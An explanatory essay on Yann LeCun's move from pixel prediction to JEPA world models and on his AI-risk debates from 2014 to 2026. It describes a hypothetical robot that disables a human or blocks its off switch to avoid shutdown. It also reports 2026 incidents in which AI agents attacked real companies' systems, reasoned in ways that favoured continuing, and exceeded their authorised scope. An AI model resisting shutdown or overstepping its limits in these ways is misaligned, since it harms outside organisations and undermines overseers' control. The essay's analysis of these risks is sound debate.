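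By then LeCun had turned away from predicting pixels. In June 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Yann LeCun has a Bold New Vision For The Future of AI* reported that he had "realized he had it wrong" about a year and a half earlier. He had been training networks to predict future frames pixel by pixel, and the task had proved too complex. He therefore changed his mind around the end of 2020, only a year after he had expected researchers to find a solution soon.

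Some of LeCun's evidence is out of date. On slides for his April lecture at Brown, LeCun (2026) still cited his work with Mathieu and Couprie to show that pixel-level prediction is blurry. But in that paper they attributed the blur to a particular loss and went on to make sharper predictions, and diffusion models do not have the problem. The same slides mention diffusion as one way to sample different futures. On a slide from 2025, LeCun also gave his stronger objection, about unpredictable detail.

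In July 2026 he complained that video generators get round this by inventing plausible details, according to French Tech Journal. Ten years earlier he had described much the same behaviour as an advantage, writing on Quora that adversarial training let a system produce "whatever it wants" as long as the discriminator accepted it.

### JEPA and the danger of collapse

LeCun proposed JEPA, his replacement for pixel prediction, in 2022. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a much shorter list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the predictor, uses the current frame's embedding to predict the next frame's. In a world model, the predictor also takes an action as input. LeCun likes to compare predicting embeddings with using the gas law $PV = nRT$, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume while ignoring the position of every molecule. He still describes JEPA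 in terms of energy, which he told Manyika was "the only way to interpret what goes on there". He has kept the GAN's idea of scoring what is plausible but dropped the network that generates the image.

LeCun is betting on JEPA at AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment, and that in early June it had about a dozen staff and no product. Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, runs AMI Labs day to day.

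Unlike pixel prediction, the method can reach zero prediction error without learning anything, because the encoder can give every frame the same embedding. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA is about preventing it.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper of which LeCun is a co-author, use a loss with only two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

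Here $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the predicted embedding of the next frame and $z_{t+1}$ is the actual one. The second term pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a bell shape that is equally wide in every direction. To check this, the program projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether the values along each line follow a bell curve. If the encoder gave every frame the same embedding, all the points on each line would land in one place and the penalty would be high. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms and is the only setting that needs much tuning.

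To plan, the program encodes the current view and a picture of the goal. It runs many action sequences through the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal's embedding, and generates new sequences similar to them. After carrying out the first few actions, it encodes the new view and plans again.

LeWorldModel has about 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA with a seven-term loss. It also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which avoids collapse by using an encoder already trained on about 124 million images. But DINO-WM did slightly better with a robot arm and a cube, and both PLDM and DINO-WM did better on the simplest test, moving between two rooms. *UniJEPA* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports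 weaker results for LeWorldModel, with a planning success of 68.9% against 74.6% for DINO-WM and a speed only four times DINO-WM's.

Maes and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned some physics. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. That fits LeCun's hope that a JEPA will learn what matters and ignore the rest. The results were less encouraging when they turned its predictions back into pictures. The general layout of the scene survived, but finer details were sometimes lost, including the angle of the robot's gripper, which a robot needs to know to pick something up.

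### The case for generating video

On 11 September 2026, LeCun told computer vision researchers to give up generative models, in a keynote at their European conference listed in ECCV's *Keynotes & Panels* (2026). In 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese version of the talk, he explains his change of mind with the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, which the current frame does not show. He therefore considers predicting pixels a false problem and thinks researchers should turn to joint embeddings, abstract representations and world models. In November he told a robotics workshop that a world model is neither a generator of realistic video nor a simulator that reproduces every physical detail, according to 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026).

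The camera example is weaker than it sounds, because an abstract representation makes it no easier to predict whether somebody will walk in, and a robot can't treat a person in the room as a detail to ignore. In principle, JEPA can handle this with an extra variable, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes, that the model can vary to represent a set of compatible futures. LeWorldModel has no such variable. It predicts a single embedding and learns from squared error, so if two futures are equally likely and the encoder represents them differently, its best prediction is their average, which is the same problem as the grey pixel. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version of JEPA that predicts a range of futures, but its developers have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

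Generative models have other advantages. They cannot collapse in the same way, because one constant output would not reproduce different frames. They also don't require choosing in advance which details to throw away, and a person can watch the predicted video and see where it goes wrong. Some already respond to actions. Maes and colleagues list several that simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike. A program can practise inside these models, so it needs less experience of the real game. Researchers have also used generated environments to evaluate robots' behaviour.

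*From language models to world models*, from CNIL, the French data protection regulator, argues that OpenAI's video generator Sora is not a world model. Sora's clips are fixed, so a viewer can't see what would have happened after a different action, and Sora gets some of the physics of forces, fluids and shadows wrong. The first objection does not apply to the game simulators. The second is more serious, because a robot that plans with false physics will fail even if the video looks good.

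Some evidence also supports LeCun's side. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study in which a video model's internal representations became useful for choosing actions because it was trained to predict instead of to reconstruct. Planning with short embeddings is also likely to take much less computation than drawing every frame of every imagined future. But Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel only with other JEPAs and with methods that learn actions directly, none of which generated video.

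## AI risk in 2014 and 2016, and the replies

On Reddit in 2014, a reader asked LeCun whether the Friendly AI effort led by Eliezer Yudkowsky was premature. Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, had argued for years that an AI more intelligent than people could destroy humanity unless its designers first worked out how to give it safe goals. LeCun replied that people were still "very, very far" from building machines intelligent enough to pose an existential risk, so there was time to think. But he called it "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

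Another reader asked LeCun about his biggest hopes and fears. He hoped AI would help people find information and protect their privacy, help doctors make decisions, and reduce traffic accidents. He wanted ethical rules for AI and expected there would be time to write them, because it would arrive progressively and not "one day out of the blue". He thought it would be no more or less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car or the internet.

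These answers leave different impressions, since many people think nuclear weapons could end humanity and nobody thinks plumbing could. Someone who copied LeCun's remarks into an online discussion a few days later at first missed the Friendly AI answer and then added it. A commenter there complained that "AI risk" could mean anything from lost jobs to five people in a basement building a program that takes over the world, so readers learned very little from an expert's yes or no.

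### Doubts about the singularity

Three months before the AMA, in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun said he believed machines would eventually rival humans in intelligence. But he said he did not really believe in the singularity, the idea popularised by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that technological progress will become explosively fast. He said AI researchers keep thinking they are on a highway when they are driving through fog in a parking lot with a brick wall at the end.

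He also gave a mathematical reason. If ability $y$ grows in proportion to itself, so that $dy/dt = ry$, growth is exponential and $y$ never becomes infinite. A singularity needs something faster, such as $dy/dt = ry^2$, which does reach infinity at a definite time. LeCun thought futurists were leaving out friction. With friction, growth might follow

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ry\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right),$$

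which gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that levels off at $K$. When $y$ is 1% of $K$, friction slows growth by only 1%, so at that stage the curve looks exponential.

This is a good argument against infinite growth, but not much of one about safety, because $K$, the level where the curve flattens, could be far above human intelligence.

### The 2016 answer and an earlier joke

On Quora, LeCun said he did not think AI would become an existential threat. According to excerpts in City AM, he said it was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He said people smart enough to build superhuman machines would probably not be stupid enough to give them unlimited power.

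He also thought people feared intelligent machines because the only intelligence they knew was human. He said the will to dominate was a human trait, and that only some humans had it. Machines would be violent or jealous only if somebody explicitly built them to be. If one AI became dangerous, he said, people could build another to destroy it. Given the same computing resources, the second would win, just as a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human.

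LeCun had already made many of these points on Facebook in February 2016, in a post he labelled as not really serious. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprinted it. LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He argued that if somebody built a malevolent AGI anyway, a narrow AI designed only to destroy it would win, because the AGI would have to use some of its resources to take over the world.

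Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He took LeCun's idea of the narrow AI to be the joke and did not reply to it. But LeCun repeated the idea on Quora five months later, and again in 2019, when he was plainly serious.

### Would people have to be stupid?

Muehlhauser agreed that any danger was probably decades away, but he thought LeCun was attacking a view that nobody held. He said he knew of no one who worried about malevolent AI. The worry was that an AI would do harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal. He quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had pointed out that a program will often set variables that aren't part of its objective to extreme values.

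Suppose a factory's output is $x = 10 + 0.001p$, where $p$ is its pollution and can be anything from 0 to 100. A program told only to maximise $x$ will set $p$ to 100. This raises pollution to its maximum for only 1% more output, because the program's objective doesn't penalise pollution. The programmer may be clever and well-meaning but have forgotten to include that penalty.

LeCun and Russell argued about this directly in September 2019, when LeCun posted *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) on Facebook. He had written the piece for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others replied under the post.

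LeCun said that a machine with a badly chosen objective could be corrected, as his employer, Facebook, had shown. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point. Facebook's system was not especially intelligent, but it reached billions of people, and competent engineers had still given it the wrong objective.

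LeCun found the story unremarkable. He said that nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so people must be able to change the objective when something goes wrong, as legislators change laws. That is a reasonable answer for Facebook, whose engineers could change the program whenever they liked. Bengio and another participant, Richard Mallah, raised two problems that can arise without anyone being stupid. Bengio worried that more powerful systems would do more damage before anyone reacted, and Mallah said that companies have strong financial reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

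### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun also assumes in his answer that the machine will let people change its objective. Critics doubt this because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will share some subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Russell had already used this argument against LeCun in Vanity Fair in 2017, in a passage reproduced on the French site Parlons Futur. He called LeCun's claim that machines would have no reason for self-preservation "simply and mathematically false", because a robot told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

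In the Facebook debate Russell put this as a small decision problem. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some probability $p$ that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the human first. If the coffee is worth 1, the expected rewards are

$$\text{go straight for the coffee: } 1 - p, \qquad \text{disable the human first: } 1 .$$

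The robot does better by disabling the human whenever $p$ is above zero, although nobody has programmed it to fear death or seek power.

LeCun replied that simple extra terms in the objective would prevent this. He is right in this example. If the objective subtracts $c$ for harming the human, the reward for disabling him is $1 - c$, and the robot leaves him alone as long as $c$ is greater than $p$. But if the robot can also block access to its off switch without hurting anyone, the penalty doesn't apply and the reward is 1 again. Zador had suggested something similar, a force field around the switch, to show that a powerful robot would have no need to kill. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. A designer can add a penalty for blocking the switch too, but has to think of that possibility first.

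LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of any task with a clear end. The argument applies less well to the example that opened the discussion, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, because that task never ends. LeCun thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

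He cited the orangutan, which is intelligent but, he said, does not try to dominate others. He argued that this would be hard to explain if subgoals were as strong as built-in drives. The orangutan does show that intelligence can exist without much desire for power. But it still tries to stay alive, and trying to stay alive is enough to make Russell's robot resist being switched off.

Russell had asked what would happen if researchers kept the same basic design and made it much more capable. LeCun's best reply was that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. He said engineers trained a program in advance, and it then did its job without using its objective, so it could not find new ways to pursue that objective. This was a fair description of the programs of 2019, but Russell had asked about later ones.

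They agreed about more than their tone suggested. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, LeCun had proposed an objective with two parts, a fixed "safeguard" and a part that learns the values of human trainers. He noted that "for once" he agreed with Russell. The learned part works much like the discriminator in a GAN, since it is trained to tell the trainers' actions from the machine's, while the machine tries to make its actions indistinguishable from theirs. In 2019 LeCun mentioned discriminators again when he suggested that powerful AI systems could help set the objectives of others. Bengio warned that such learned discriminators tend to be biased, and that optimising a generator against a fixed one does not work.

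LeCun accepted that powerful machines would need safeguards, and expected people to get them right. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. Taken literally, the remaining 0.1% chance amounts to about eight million deaths on average if failure would kill everyone.

### One AI against another

LeCun's plan for a second AI relies on specialisation. Suppose both machines have computing power $C$, and the dangerous one spends a fraction $f$ of it on other plans. It has $(1-f)C$ left for defending itself, while the second AI can spend all of $C$ on attacking it, an advantage of $1/(1-f)$. If $f$ is 20%, the advantage is 1.25 to 1. But if finding a hidden program takes twice as much computing as hiding one, that advantage is too small and the dangerous AI survives.

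Equal computing power is also a strong assumption. Gaining resources is a subgoal that instrumental convergence predicts, so a dangerous AI might already have more resources than its opponent by the time anyone built that opponent. Bengio took Russell's sarcastic remark about the National Rifle Association to mean that armed defensive robots could make matters worse, since their objectives could be badly chosen too.

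LeCun's virus example shows that something unintelligent can kill a human, but it is awkward for him. A virus has no will to dominate and no jealousy, and it can be deadly without anyone giving it either. Muehlhauser and Russell were making a similar point about AI.

### Did his view harden?

In May 2014 LeCun wrote on Reddit that AI risk deserved serious attention, and in July 2016 he wrote on Quora that it would become real only through great stupidity. The difference may be partly due to the questions he was asked. The Reddit reader had asked whether a particular research effort was worthwhile, but City AM does not print the question he was answering on Quora.

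The public argument had also changed by 2016. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about AI, and journalists wanted experts who disagreed. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, from May 2015, criticises articles for repeatedly quoting the same few sceptics, including LeCun. It argues that the two camps were close, since both thought human-level AI was a long way off and neither wanted to ban research. In an extract published in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015), both camps want a few bright people to work on the problem without panic, though the sceptics put more stress on avoiding panic and the believers on doing the work.

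Still, his argument did change. In 2014 he reassured readers by saying there was plenty of time. In 2016 he also said that people would not need to be very smart to avoid disaster, a claim that does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Early in 2015 he had told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that some things were so far off that there was no reason to worry about them yet, which already shows less concern than taking them very seriously. His view probably did harden, though the 2017 slides show that he was still thinking about safeguards.

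He became firmer still as AI improved. In 2023 Bengio and Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. LeCun said the idea smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He also compared discussing AI safety to discussing airliner safety in 1890, before anyone had a working design.

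### The incidents of 2026

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun used aircraft to make a different point, saying that with proper safety standards developing AI was safer than building jets, as 박 reported. He called an AI takeover science fiction, saying that today's systems are not intelligent enough to control humanity and that progress comes gradually in many separate areas. He opposed slowing development.

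In 2019 LeCun said there would be mistakes with AI, as with any new technology, and mentioned that early jetliners lost wings. The comparison works as long as the first serious mistakes are small enough to survive. Gradual progress makes that more likely, which is why much of his case has depended on it since 2014.

Some small failures had already happened. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers. Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about such incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to these incidents, though he was not worried "at all" about extinction either. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed"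 sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies run risky programs.

He also attacked the people giving the warnings. He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety, "super toxic", and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". LeCun now runs a company built on the belief that LLMs are a dead end, so he, like Amodei, has a commercial interest in this dispute.

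Anthropic's account partly supports him. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published three weeks before the interview, examines four incidents in security exercises that an outside partner built and Anthropic ran on its own models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in an environment properly isolated from the internet. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

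In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, which is roughly LeCun's explanation. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor security and the models' behaviour. According to the September assessment, the models read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and were reckless about possible harm.

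To test this, Anthropic restarted its models partway through the incidents and changed what they could see. Claude Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when given clearer signs that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

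Anthropic also built a simulated version of a badly configured exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. All three ran in the same environment, so a leaky sandbox cannot explain the difference. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that they thought the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over well to real systems.

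Another incident fits LeCun's explanation less well, because no sandbox had leaked. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the institute had intended, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). LeCun could still blame the people who set up the test, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

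None of this comes close to human extinction, and LeCun can fairly say that people noticed the failures and began to fix them. But his explanation sounds very much like Russell's warning, which Muehlhauser had quoted ten years earlier, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". LeCun finds it reassuring that an agent does what it was asked to do, while Russell sees that as how the harm comes about. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September, the instructions set a goal without saying which systems were off limits.

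The explanation also fits badly with what LeCun said on Quora in 2016, when he expected people clever enough to build superhuman machines to be sensible about controlling them. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He does not think their models are close to superhuman, but these are some of the companies most likely to build such a machine if anyone does.
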